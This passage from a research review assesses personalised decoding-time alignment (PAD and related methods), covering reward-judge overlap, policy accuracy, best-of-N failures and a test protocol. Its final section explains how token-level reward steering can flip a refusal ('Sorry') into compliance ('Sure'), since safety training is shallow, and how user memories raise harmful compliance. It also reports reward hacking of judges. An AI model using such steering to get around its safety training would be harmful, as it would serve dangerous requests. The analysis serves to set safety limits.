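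The reward scores warrant caution because the models that gave them probably also labelled most of PAD's training pairs. Chen and colleagues cite Rewards-in-Context for both the scoring and the labelling. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) use the same helpfulness and humour judges in *MATO* and also trace them to earlier work that includes Rewards-in-Context. Chen and colleagues never name the labelling models, so the overlap is an inference.

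For example, suppose the humour judge wrongly gives extra credit for exclamation marks. During labelling, the answer with more exclamation marks tends to become the "chosen" one. PAD's reward model learns to reward them, steering puts more of them into the text, and the humour judge then gives the text a higher test score even though readers find it no funnier. Testing with the same judge can't reveal this problem, but testing with a judge that has different faults could.

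Real faults of this kind are plausible. Li, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* that the humour judge was trained on a dataset of jokes. It may therefore reward resembling written jokes more than a light touch in a useful answer. The helpfulness and harmlessness judges were trained on HH-RLHF, which also supplied most of PAD's training conversations.

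The overlap distorts some comparisons more than others. Chen and colleagues reproduced MORLHF with the Rewards-in-Context code, which gives MORLHF much the same advantage as PAD. Prompting gets no such advantage, so PAD's lead over prompting is more doubtful than its lead over MORLHF. Luo and colleagues, who didn't test PAD, found that methods trained on the helpfulness and humour judges, including MORLHF, were more prone to exploit the judges' weaknesses without producing meaningful answers.

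ArmoRM offers a partial check because it wasn't used in the Rewards-in-Context recipe. On P-Soups, with one preference at a time, its helpfulness score rose from 0.63 to 0.67 and its harmlessness score fell from 0.97 to 0.93. On HelpSteer2, helpfulness rose by 0.08 and harmlessness fell by 0.01. ArmoRM's scores cover a narrower range, and its harmlessness scores had little room to rise, so the sizes of the changes aren't comparable. Still, the gain in harmlessness disappears when ArmoRM is the judge, although GPT-4's judgments did show one.

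ArmoRM isn't a good measure of personal fit either. Ma and colleagues found that it and three other general-purpose reward models were poor at picking the answer closest to what the user had written.

### Unseen preferences

PAD did better than prompting on eight unseen preferences. Each was for answers that were either expert or preliminary (apparently meaning elementary), either informative or concise, and either creative or factual. PAD also had a higher win rate against the base model than MetaAligner did on all eight, with GPT-4 as the only judge.

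The wording of these preferences was new, but most of them resemble labels in the training data. HelpSteer2's labels cover complexity, verbosity and correctness, which are close to "expert", "informative" and "factual". Only "creative" looks really new. A harder test would use preferences unrelated to the training labels, such as metric units or British spelling.

In one of the printed examples, a user who wants "preliminary, concise, and factual" answers asks what to do in Okinawa for four days. The prompted answer and PAD's answer each run to about 185 words and list five activities. GPT-4 rated them equally concise but preferred PAD's for its more precise detail, such as the names of beaches and the mention of the Kerama Islands. PAD can apparently win a comparison for a user who wants short answers even when its answer is no shorter than the other one.

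### Other base models

Chen and colleagues then used the same reward model to steer four other base models. Each cell gives the reward score without and with steering:

| Base model | Mean reward | Humour | GPT-4 prefers PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.61, 0.96 | −0.10, 0.53 | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53, 1.20 | −0.95, 0.93 | 75% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.97, 0.96 | 1.38, 1.08 | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.21, 1.45 | 1.59, 1.97 | 85% |

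Llama 2 Chat is the exception. Its humour score fell from 1.38 to 1.08, and GPT-4 preferred its steered answers for humour only 56% of the time, which would be 28 of 50 prompts. Llama 3 Instruct started with a higher score and still improved, so a high starting score doesn't explain the fall. Mistral gained the most despite coming from a different model family than the reward model, so that difference doesn't explain it either. Anyone who wants to steer a new base model has to test each preference on that model.

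The mean for Llama 2 Chat may in fact have gone up. Chen and colleagues seem to have swapped the two harmlessness columns in these results. The scores listed under ArmoRM reach 1.14, but ArmoRM's harmlessness scores never exceed 1.00 in the main results. Swapping the columns back changes the means from 0.97 and 0.96 to 0.99 and 1.03.

Without any steering, Llama 3 Instruct scored 1.59 for humour, more than the 1.50 that PAD achieved with the less thoroughly trained version of Llama 3 in the main test. The comparison is rough because the paper doesn't specify which prompts it used for the other base models. But a better base model may already do some of what steering adds to a weak one.

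### What the developers concede

Chen and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Steering slows generation considerably, and they don't know the best way to use the extra computation. They think the field still lacks reliable tests of personalised alignment. Their tests use explicitly stated preferences, whereas a real user's preferences are often only implied by the request or by earlier conversations. The reward scores sometimes conflict with GPT-4's judgements, and the reward model can be unreliable.

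### Later reruns and comparisons

At least one outside group has repeated the main experiment. Li and colleagues found no released code in 2025, so they wrote their own version of PAD from the paper. They apparently used the same base model, with the same three reward models as judges:

| Preference | P-Soups, published | P-Soups, rerun | HelpSteer2, published | HelpSteer2, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
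| Helpful | 1.31 | 1.41 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Humour | 1.50 | 0.86 | 1.57 | 1.10 |
| All three at once | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Helpfulness and harmlessness scores were close to the published values. Humour scores were much lower than published, though still 1.7 points above the unsteered model on P-Soups and 1.6 points above it on HelpSteer2. The scores for all three at once were better than those Chen and colleagues reported. The main pattern is therefore the same, including the large share of the gain that comes from humour, but the size of the humour effect depends on details that the paper does not specify.

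Li and colleagues tested their own method, HoE, which combines adapters fine-tuned for different preferences. They compared the methods in 14 settings, using seven combinations of preferences on each of two sets of prompts. HoE came first in 11 and PAD in the other three. HoE was trained with the same reward models that scored the test, so its lead has the same weakness as PAD's. Some of the other scores may not be new measurements. On both sets of prompts, the scores for all three preferences at once from the base model, Rewards-in-Context and MetaAligner match Chen and colleagues' published scores to two decimal places.

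Three of PAD's developers also worked on Persona-judge, the method that switches between two prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested Persona-judge on P-Soups with the same base model as PAD and reported nearly the same figures for the rival methods, but they left PAD out of the comparison. GPT-4 preferred Persona-judge's answers to the base model's 84% of the time for helpfulness and 98% for harmlessness. PAD's figures were 74% and 92% when it was steered toward one preference at a time. If there were 50 prompts, the difference is five answers for helpfulness and three for harmlessness.

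The reward scores don't show whether Persona-judge or PAD works better, because the two were tested with different numbers of preferences. Persona-judge averaged 0.93 over the four scores for helpfulness and harmlessness while serving two preferences. PAD's published scores average 0.99 with one preference at a time and 0.85 with three at once. This group could easily have run a direct comparison.

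Most later work mentions PAD without testing it. Yu and colleagues cite it as an example of a method that gives each user a single fixed profile, then use Drift as the steering method in their experiments. Luo and colleagues list its features in a table but don't run it. The tests of PARM and UniARM don't include it either. How PAD compares with these newer methods is therefore unknown.

The published results also don't cover recent or large base models. Chen and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. Newer models follow written preferences better, which leaves less for steering to add. Luo and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, questions with four preferences each, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Without the preferences, 43% of the answers were acceptable on all four. Stating them in the prompt raised this to 70%, and the best of five steering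 methods, none of which uses a separate reward model, reached 75%. In the PAD paper's test on P-Soups with three preferences at once, the rates from GPT-4's judgments were similarly close, at 76% for prompting and 78% for PAD.

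## Testing whether the output matches what the user wants

Most published scores for PAD and competing methods come from reward models or GPT-4, not the user. A more convincing test compares a system's behaviour with something the user chose or wrote. Researchers have done this in three ways: ranking pairs of responses with the reward model, ranking them with the combined score used in decoding, and comparing text the system generates with the user's own.

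### Three levels of test

Suppose a user has compared 100 pairs of answers and the developer has kept 20 out of training. The easiest test is reward-model accuracy, the share of those 20 pairs in which the reward model gives a higher score to the answer the user chose. This test doesn't involve the base model.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, propose a stricter version called policy accuracy. It uses the same pairs but ranks the answers by the score that guides decoding:

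$$s(x,y)=\sum_t\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\lambda\,r(x,y_{\le t})\big]$$

where *r* is the user's reward for the text up to and including token *t*. If the rewards favour the chosen answer by 2 in total but the base model's log-probability is 5 higher for the rejected one, the reward model ranks the pair correctly and the combined score at λ = 1 gets it wrong.

Both tests use existing answers. Testing what the system writes requires prompts that the user has also answered, so that the two texts can be compared. Few datasets contain such prompts, which is one reason so many papers report only reward-model accuracy.

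### Accurate reward models that steer badly

Rezk and colleagues trained reward models on one group of users, adapted them to new users from some of their comparisons, and tested them on the rest:

| Dataset | What users compare | Training users | New users | Reward model | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | Summaries of Reddit posts | 10 | 31 | 135M parameters | 135M to 1.7B |
| PRISM | Chatbot answers | 1,232 | 139 | 0.5B | 0.5B to 7B |
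| Pref-LaMP | Titles of research papers | 485 | 126 | 0.5B | 0.5B to 7B |

They tested LoRe, PReF, VPL and PAL, which represent each user by a vector or a point, and MPU, a simple method that trains a small scoring network for each user. For comparison, they included GenARM and two global reward models, none of which had any information about the user. Most of the methods steered the language model as ARGS does, by scoring unfinished text.

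These are the TLDR results, with policy accuracy for the 1.7-billion-parameter base model:

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | 87.0% | – |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| MPU, averaged version | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Global reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GenARM | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| Global reward model, second version | 38.7% | 62.5% |
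| Base model alone | – | 64.6% |

LoRe did well on both measures and beat the unsteered base model by 16 points. Every other method that can steer scored below the base model. PAL had the most accurate reward model, but its design doesn't allow steering, so it has no policy accuracy.

Rezk and colleagues use Kendall's τ to measure how well one column predicts the other. It is the share of pairs of methods that both columns put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.31 for the smallest base model and 0.08 to 0.09 for the other two. A τ of 0.08 means the two measures agree on the order of two methods about 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Even this modest link depends on LoRe. Using the averages in the table, τ is −0.14 with LoRe and −0.52 without it, so among the remaining methods the more accurate reward models tended to do worse.

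LoRe's success shows that a small user vector can work for decoding, not just ranking. But the TLDR users differed only in which of two styles they preferred, and LoRe had two base rewards to represent that difference. On PRISM, where people's tastes vary more, LoRe's policy accuracy was about 57%, while a global reward model reached 64.5%.

The PRISM figures are noisy. Measuring policy accuracy takes a lot of compute, so the main PRISM test used one comparison per new user, 139 in all. The global reward model's own accuracy was 77.9% on those comparisons and 64.5% on the full set. It still came first on the full set, but its lead over PReF, the best personalised method, shrank from 3.6 points to 1.8.

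Policy accuracy is also sensitive to an arbitrary offset in the rewards. Adding 1 to every reward changes neither the reward model's ranking of two answers nor the token that steering picks, because every candidate gains the same amount. But the formula for policy accuracy adds λ for every token, so an answer that is ten tokens longer gains 10λ on its competitor. Ordinary reward models have such an offset because the pairwise loss doesn't fix it. Rezk and colleagues divide the base model's score by answer length when they use it alone, but not when they add a reward. Some of the disagreement between the two measures may therefore come from answer length. Comparing the actual text avoids this problem.

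### Comparing the output with the user's own words

Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP for that comparison. Each prompt is the abstract of a research paper, and the user's own text is the title the researcher gave the paper. The system writes a title, and ROUGE measures how much of its wording matches the researcher's.

Suppose the researcher wrote the title "Sparse attention for long documents" and the system wrote "Long documents with efficient sparse attention". ROUGE-1 counts the single words that appear in both. There are four, which is 4/5 of the researcher's words and 4/6 of the system's. The usual score combines these fractions as 2 × 4/(5 + 6) = 0.73, often written as 73. ROUGE-L counts only matches in the same order, so it counts two words here and gives 0.36. "Handling lengthy texts cheaply" would score zero on both, although it means nearly the same as the researcher's title.

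The alternative to steering in this test was in-context personalisation, which puts eight of the user's past examples in the prompt and uses no reward model. The program either picked the examples at random or retrieved those whose abstracts were most similar to the new one. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

| Base model | No personalisation | Global reward model | LoRe | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
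|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 1.5B | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| 3B | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| 7B | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 48.9 |

With the 7B model, retrieved examples beat LoRe, the best reward-guided method, by 2.9 points. If titles have ten words, that is one extra matching word in every three or four titles. The gain is modest, but about six times what steering added. Retrieved examples also scored highest on BERTScore, which compares meaning through a language model's internal representations, with 72.2 against 70.8 for LoRe and 70.2 without personalisation.

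Steering's advantage over putting examples in the prompt depends on the size of the base model. The 0.5B model did slightly worse with examples than without them, presumably because it couldn't make much use of a long prompt. At 1.5B, steering still worked better than examples. From 3B upwards, examples worked better, and using more than eight improved the larger models further.

LoRe and the global reward model scored within 0.03 points of each other at every size, though their accuracy at ranking titles was 66% and 85%. The simplest explanation is that neither changed the titles much, and their small lead over the unsteered model came from something they shared, such as a detail of the decoding program. In any case, LoRe's user vectors added nothing measurable to the text.

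Policy accuracy did not predict the quality of the titles either. The second version of the global reward model had the best policy accuracy of any reward model at 7B (78%), but its titles scored only 38.9. Across the methods, Kendall's τ between policy accuracy and ROUGE-1 was between −0.16 and −0.02, depending on the base model.

### Why the steering reward can't be the judge

Rezk and colleagues also repeated a test from earlier work on reward-guided decoding, in which the reward model that steered the text is also used to measure whether it improved. At 7B, GenARM's reward model scored the steered title above the unsteered one in 99.8% of cases, but ROUGE-1 fell from 45.5 to 45.2. Output steered by the global reward model had a win rate of 99.9% when scored by that same model.

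A high win rate is almost guaranteed when the reward model that steers the output also judges it. Even a reward model that assigns every text a random number would produce one. If the program writes ten answers, keeps the one with the highest number, and compares it with a fresh answer, the kept answer wins whenever the highest of the eleven numbers is among the first ten, which happens 91% of the time. The user gets no benefit from this selection. Steering at every token selects much more strongly than choosing among ten answers, so a win rate near 100% shows only that the program is raising the reward.

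Using a separate judge avoids this problem. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) develops its method with one reward throughout the theory but uses a different judge in the experiments. PAD's published test also used separate judges, though they were probably not fully independent.

### How far the study reaches

Rezk and colleagues found evidence against personalised reward models, but it isn't conclusive about PAD, which they did not test. PAD relies on a reward model that is both personalised and designed to score single tokens, and there was none in the study. GenARM, the closest to PAD, was the only one designed to score single tokens, but it had no information about the user. The personalised reward models were all designed to score finished answers, and ARGS-style decoding is known to work badly with such models.

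The reward models were also small. A 0.5B model guided a base model up to 14 times its size, while PAD's reward model has 8 billion parameters. *PARM* improved a 7B model with a 1.1B reward model, but on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, where the differences between answers are less subtle than those between titles one researcher likes and dislikes.

Some of the methods differ from their published versions. Rezk and colleagues rebuilt PReF so that it could score one response at a time. They also trained it on real PRISM conversations, whereas PReF's developers had used a language model to simulate 50 users' choices for every prompt. One version of LoRe ran without the pretrained reward model it normally starts from. The scores for P-DPO, a method that fine-tunes the language model instead of steering it, are identical for all four model sizes, so they evidently come from one small model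 and don't show how P-DPO performs with larger ones.

The task itself may matter most, because it leaves little for a personalised reward model to learn. In Pref-LaMP, the rejected title belongs to a different paper on a similar subject. A reader who knows nothing about the researcher can usually tell which title fits the abstract, and the global reward model picked the right title 85% of the time.

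Retrieved examples have the opposite advantage, because researchers write several papers on one subject and the titles of a person's most similar papers often contain the terms that the new title needs. Part of the 2.9 points may reflect shared vocabulary rather than taste. Retrieving examples from other researchers in the same field would separate the two, but the study did not test this. Random examples from the user, which are less likely to share the new paper's subject, also helped by about 2 points at 7B.

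Word overlap is a narrow measure, but it can be useful when the user wrote the reference text. Ma and colleagues, who also used it to test their small ranker, argue that the wording of such a text reflects the user's own choices of style, which measures of meaning tend to ignore. Because they had trained the ranker on ROUGE-L, they also checked its selections with BLEU, another word-overlap measure that they hadn't used in training. This is a sensible precaution, but BLEU and ROUGE share most of their weaknesses. For example, both can give a low score to a good answer that the user didn't think of.

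No developer of the tested methods appears to have published a reply. Rezk and colleagues point to a report on LoRe's code page that errors in preparing the PRISM data affected the published results and that the released code doesn't reproduce them.

### Why reward models miss good answers

Rezk and colleagues show that personalised rewards often fail, but they don't show much about why. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) look for the reasons in a simpler setting, best-of-N, where a 4-billion-parameter model writes up to 30 answers for a user and a reward model picks one. They use five writing tasks, from news headlines to product reviews, and measure quality by ROUGE against the user's real text. The "perfect" choice is the answer with the highest ROUGE score.

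In one of the two kinds of failure found, the reward model gives nearly the same score to all of a user's candidate answers. When each user had their own ordinary reward model, this happened to 15% of users, averaged over the tasks. It was more common among users whose candidate answers were all about equally good, because a model trained to minimise squared error can then do quite well by always predicting the average.

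For some prompts, higher-scoring answers tend to be worse. This happened on 25% of prompts with the ordinary per-user models and 31% with a global reward model. Zhang and He call this reward hacking, but that term may be too strong for some of these cases. Random scores would also correlate negatively with quality on about half of all prompts, so the global model's 46% on paper titles looks more like guessing. On headlines, however, the global model did worse than random selection when the prompt included a description of the user and retrieved examples. Its choices scored 0.316, compared with 0.376 for random ones.

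#### The scaling formula

These failures reduce the gain from choosing among *N* candidates. If the candidates' quality follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best one exceeds the mean by roughly σ*c*√(ln *N*), where *c* is a constant. A perfect reward model would choose that candidate. If an imperfect model's scores have a correlation of ρ with quality, and the relation is roughly linear, the candidate it scores highest is on average only ρ times as far above the mean.

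Now let *a* be the share of users with near-constant scores, who gain nothing, and *h* the share of the remaining prompts with a negative correlation. With ρ₊ and ρ₋ as the average correlations on the good and bad prompts, the expected quality is

$$\mu+(1-a)\big[(1-h)\,\rho_{+}-h\,|\rho_{-}|\big]\,\sigma c\sqrt{\ln N}$$

The factor in front of σ is the effective correlation, the fraction of the perfect gain that the reward model delivers. For headlines it works out as follows:

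| Reward model | *a* | *h* | ρ₊ | ρ₋ | Effective correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 33% | 45% | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.02 |
| Per user | 20% | 33% | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.09 |
| Per user, probabilistic | 0% | 8% | 0.52 | −0.17 | 0.47 |

For the ordinary per-user model, the sum is 0.80 × (0.67 × 0.27 − 0.33 × 0.20) = 0.09. Generating more candidate answers can't make up for this low value, because going from 5 candidates to 30 raises √(ln *N*) by only 45%, while moving from the second row to the third multiplies the gain by five.

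The formula's predictions differed from the measured ROUGE scores by 2.9% on average. Most of the ROUGE score is there without any selection, so a small error in the total can be a large share of the gain from selection. The global model also made headlines worse, whereas the formula predicts a tiny improvement. Selection depends on the few highest-scoring candidates, and a correlation over all candidates can fail to show problems among those few.

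#### The probabilistic remedy

Zhang and He's remedy is to have the reward model predict a variance *v* along with the expected quality *m*. For a candidate of true quality *q*, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\log v+\frac{(q-m)^2}{2v}$$

In training, the loss pulls *m* toward *q* with a strength proportional to (*q* − *m*)/*v*, where *v* is the variance. An error of 0.1 gives a strength of 10 if *v* is 0.01, but only 2.5 if *v* is 0.04. When the model can't predict a candidate's quality well, it can raise *v* instead of distorting *m*. The first term of the loss stops it from raising *v* everywhere. A second loss trains the model to rank the better candidates correctly. At test time the program uses only *m*, and using *v* as well did not improve the results.

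On headlines, choosing at random gave a ROUGE score of about 0.13, and the ordinary per-user model scored 0.139. Predicting the variance raised the score to 0.156, and adding the ranking loss as well raised it to 0.179. The ranking loss had no effect on the ordinary model.

Zhang and He report that the remedy closes 51% to 84% of the gap between a random and a perfect choice. The 51% is for paper titles with a description of the user in the prompt, and the 84% is for product reviews with both a description and retrieved examples. The true range is probably wider, because their scores for headlines with retrieved examples alone work out to 49%, and repeating that test with a larger pool of candidates gives about 25%.

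The reward model was trained on ROUGE scores and the test also used ROUGE, which may have favoured it, but the methods ranked the same on headlines under BERTScore. A bigger obstacle for most applications is having too little data from each user. With a tenth of each user's examples, the headline the reward model picked from 30 scored 0.130, practically the same as a random choice.

### What carries over to steering

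Best-of-N selects among finished answers, and PAD scores tokens in an unfinished one, so the scaling formula doesn't apply to PAD. The role of the correlation does carry over. Under the steering formula for whole responses, a small guidance weight changes the average quality by about

$$\lambda\,\rho\,\sigma_r\,\sigma$$

where σ_r is the standard deviation of the reward over the base model's answers and σ that of their quality. If σ_r is 2, σ is 10 points and λ is 0.5, a correlation of 0.1 adds one point and a correlation of −0.2 takes away two.

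When a user's scores are nearly constant, σ_r is close to zero and steering has almost no effect. Raising λ for such a user amplifies the noise left in the scores. On prompts where the correlation is negative, a larger λ makes the answer worse. Using one λ for everyone can therefore help on average and still harm a substantial minority of users.

Balashankar and colleagues rescale rewards for each prompt, replacing the raw score with the share of the reference model's answers that score lower. They found that this reduces reward hacking when the reward is used for fine-tuning. It would even out the strength of steering across prompts and users. But it can't fix a negative correlation, because it doesn't change the order of the answers.

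Token steering can fail in more ways than best-of-N, because its token rewards are only approximate, while best-of-N returns an answer that the base model wrote from start to finish. A reward model that can't pick a user's favourite among 30 finished answers is unlikely to do better with half a sentence, so best-of-N is a quick first test. A reward model that passes may still fail at token steering.

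### A benchmark built on personal requirements

An answer can also be checked by whether it covers what the user wanted, not only by whether it matches the user's wording. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset that lists, for each question, what the user who asked it wanted covered. From these lists, or rubrics, the researchers made 2,830 pairs of answers about the arts, lifestyle and society. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer in each pair to satisfy the rubric and the other to avoid it.

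Human annotators gave the chosen answers 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's requirements and the rejected ones about 1.5. The two were meant to be equally good otherwise, but the chosen answers also scored slightly higher for helpfulness (4.9 or more, compared with 4.3 to 4.6), so a reward model can get some pairs right from general quality alone.

The best accuracy in any of the three areas was 75.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash. The same model reached 98% to 99% with the rubric in its prompt. Ma and colleagues conclude that current reward models struggle with personal preferences. But they tested most of the models without any information about the user, and no model can tell two people apart without it. The 75.9% mainly measures how much personal requirements overlap with ordinary good advice.

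The runs that included user information are more informative. Adding a user's past questions to the prompt of an off-the-shelf reward model made it less accurate. Having another model first turn those questions into a predicted rubric helped. VPL scored 58% to 67% without a user profile and 63% to 71% with one. PAL scored about chance without a profile and 52% to 57% with one. The benchmark has only one question per user, so neither method could learn from a user's comparisons as its developers intended.

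Ma and colleagues then had six reward models each choose the best of 16 answers, and a larger language model checked the chosen answers against the rubrics. The rank correlation between accuracy on the benchmark and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.26. When they instead used each reward model to fine-tune a language model, the correlation was 0.37. The correlations for two older benchmarks were lower, at 0.14 or less, but with six models a correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The least accurate of the six reward models came second in both tests. This fits Rezk and colleagues' finding, from other data and methods, that accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to the quality of the output.

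### When a language model can judge

Asking real users is slow, so many papers use a language model to judge answers in their place. The personalised reward model paper *P-GenRM* (2026) had three models from different companies rate each answer from 1 to 5, given the user's past preferences. Using three judges reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but it doesn't help if none of them can infer what the user likes.

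Zhang and He give reason to doubt that language models can judge whether a text matches what a user wants. They showed a strong language model a user's past headlines and had it score 30 candidates. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with ROUGE. ROUGE could be at fault, but the model also gave the user's actual headline an average rank of 12.7, compared with 15.5 expected by chance. A smaller model that compared headlines in pairs agreed with ROUGE 49.9% of the time.

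In *Personalized RewardBench*, by contrast, the judge was given the user's written requirements and agreed with the human annotators on 97.5% of pairs. The pairs were easy because one answer in each had been written to fail. Even so, a language model seems much better at checking an answer against stated requirements than at inferring a person's taste from a few examples.

### A test protocol

A developer who wants to know whether steering works for a particular base model and group of users could proceed as follows:

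1. Collect prompts that real users have answered themselves, or ask users to compare answers. Keep some users out of training entirely. Cover several topics for each person, since preferences can change with the prompt.
2. Run at least five systems on the same prompts: the base model alone, the base model with the preference stated in the prompt, the base model with retrieved examples from the user, steering with a global reward model, and steering with the personalised one. Give them all the same decoding settings, so that a switch from sampling to greedy decoding doesn't pass for personalisation.
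3. Run the personalised system again with another user's vector, to check that the vector affects the output.
4. Choose λ and the number of retrieved examples on a separate set of users, with a measure other than the steering reward.
5. Have the users compare the answers without knowing which system wrote them. About 200 independent comparisons are enough to detect a true win rate of 60%, and about 800 to detect 55%. If users aren't available, measure the overlap with their own text, add a measure of meaning, and give any language-model judge a written list of what the user wants.
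6. Report results for each user as well as the average, including how many users got worse answers from steering than from retrieved examples.

Published tests of steering leave out the in-context system in step 2 more often than any other system. It takes little work to add, and the search is quick. In a similar set-up, Yu and colleagues found that looking up a user's relevant preferences took about 5% of the total time for an answer.

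## Setting limits on what a user's preferences can change

Steering can weaken the effect of a model's safety training without changing its weights. The base model gives high scores to the tokens that begin a refusal, but the token reward can raise the scores of other tokens. If the reward for complying with a dangerous request is large enough, the program picks a different opening and continues the answer from there.

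### How a reward overturns a refusal

Suppose that, after a harmful request, the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 95% and "Sure" 5%. The gap in log-probability is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or 2.94. Greedy decoding switches to "Sure" when

$$\lambda\,\big[\text{reward of "Sure"}-\text{reward of "Sorry"}\big]>2.94$$

For "Sure" to become the more likely choice, its reward has to be more than 2.94 higher at λ = 1, or more than 1.47 higher at λ = 2. Under sampling, the chance of "Sure" rises gradually. At λ = 1, a reward lead of 1 raises it from 5% to 13%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 28%.

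PAD chooses only among the base model's ten most likely tokens, but this offers little protection. Even when the base model gives "Sorry" a 95% probability, any other token with a probability above 0.5% is certain to be in the top ten, so PAD can still choose it.

Changing one token may be enough to make the base model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on the memory of personalised agents, cites evidence that safety training is "shallow in the token dimension", meaning that it mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If the reward model steers the answer to begin with "Sure", the base model may carry on complying with little further influence from the reward.

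The user may also control the reward that is supposed to prevent this. In *PARM*, users divide their weight between helpfulness and harmlessness, and they can set harmlessness to zero. In one of the paper's examples, the steered model complies with a harmful request at this setting but refuses the same request when all the weight is on harmlessness. The training data label the two qualities separately, so a fuller answer to a dangerous question can count as the more helpful one. The base model in that example, Alpaca-7B, had little safety training, and a model with more might have refused.

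A PAD user could in principle ask for harmful responses, because PAD accepts preferences in free text and its theory allows negative entries in *w*. PAD has no dedicated harmlessness setting, and Chen and colleagues did not test any preference for harmful responses.

### Measured effects on safety and reasoning

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, introduced the term "personalization tax" for the general abilities a model loses when it adapts to individuals. They took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and fine-tuned a separate copy on each user's choices. They also fine-tuned a global reward model on everyone's choices. Then they ran all of them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly, for two sets of simulated users:

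| Reward model | P-Soups: users' choices | Safety | Reasoning | PersonalLLM: users' choices | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 51 | 92 | 84 | 62 | 92 | 84 |
| One per user | 66 | 82 | 77 | 77 | 88 | 83 |
| Global | 49 | 70 | 58 | 73 | 83 | 75 |

The per-user models lost some safety and reasoning, but the global model lost more, so "personalization tax" is a slightly misleading name. Much of the loss probably comes from fine-tuning on data that has little to do with safety. The global model also had to learn from contradictory labels, since the P-Soups users disagree on practically every pair. The per-user models lost nothing on a third dataset, of summaries, where users mostly agree. The paper's headline figure of a decline of up to 20% is larger than any safety or reasoning loss of the per-user models in these results.

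These tests evaluated reward models without using them to steer a language model. In a PAD-type system, the base model keeps its abilities, and the damage affects the user only through the token rewards.

Describing the user in the prompt instead of using a reward model can also make a language model less safe. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to five language models, with and without three memories retrieved from the user's harmless past conversations. With the memories, an automatic judge found that the models gave real help more often. The relative increase ranged from 16% for GPT-4o-mini with one memory system (from 23% of requests to 27%) to 244% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with another (from 9% to 31%). The rate rose mainly when the memories shared a theme with the request, apparently because they made the user's reason for asking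 seem innocent. Adding a step that checks for this mistake reduced the effect.

Direct measurements of decoding-time steering are scarcer. Besides the fall in PAD's helpfulness and harmlessness scores at large λ, *STEER-Away*, a bachelor's thesis by Trache (2026), measured how a related method affects general knowledge. The method steers Llama 3.1 8B away from the kind of toxic language that a given user seems to dislike most. It runs the same model under a respectful prompt and a hostile one and adds a multiple of the difference between their logits, without using a reward model.

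At the highest strength, the answers' toxicity scores moved 12.7% closer to those of answers users had accepted. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by less than 1%. A simpler version without the respectful prompt lost more accuracy at high strengths.

That evidence is encouraging but limited. Each MMLU answer was a single token, so the test can't detect errors that build up over a long answer. At the lowest strength, the toxicity scores moved 8.7% *further* from the accepted answers, which is odd for such weak steering and suggests that the measure is noisy. The thesis's experiments also steer towards politer text, so they don't cover users who want the reverse.

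### Who should set the limits

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes three levels of rules, in which a lower level can't override a higher one. The top level is the law, which forbids things like incitement to genocide for everybody. Each provider then sets its own limits on what is legal but risky or disputed. One company might let users have a model with far-right or far-left values, while another might allow only centrist positions. Users decide the rest, such as reading level and style.

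The argument for the upper levels is that a user's settings can hurt other people. If someone personalises a model to write racist abuse, other people have to read it. A steering system should therefore put legal requirements and the provider's rules in parts of the score that don't depend on *w*.

The opposing worry is that fixed norms are the norms of a few people. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues pointed out in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) that five contractors supplied half the feedback for one well-known model, and about 20 workers supplied 80% for another. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooling such judgements fails people in the minority. If 60% of labellers like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct with everyone. Chen and colleagues similarly say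 that PAD can serve underrepresented users fairly, but their experiments, which had no real users, don't test this.

Dong and colleagues found some evidence for the minority argument. One of their eight PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The global reward model correctly predicted 35% of this user's choices, while a reward model trained for that user alone predicted 71%. Personalisation didn't always help, though. VPL, which infers a user vector from comparisons, matched the global model's accuracy to two decimal places for all eight users, as one would expect if the vector had no effect on its predictions.

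The two sides agree more than they appear to. Gârbacea also wants factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties to be the same for all users, while style can vary freely. On value-laden topics, she would allow personalisation only with transparency and user control. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what counts as harm.

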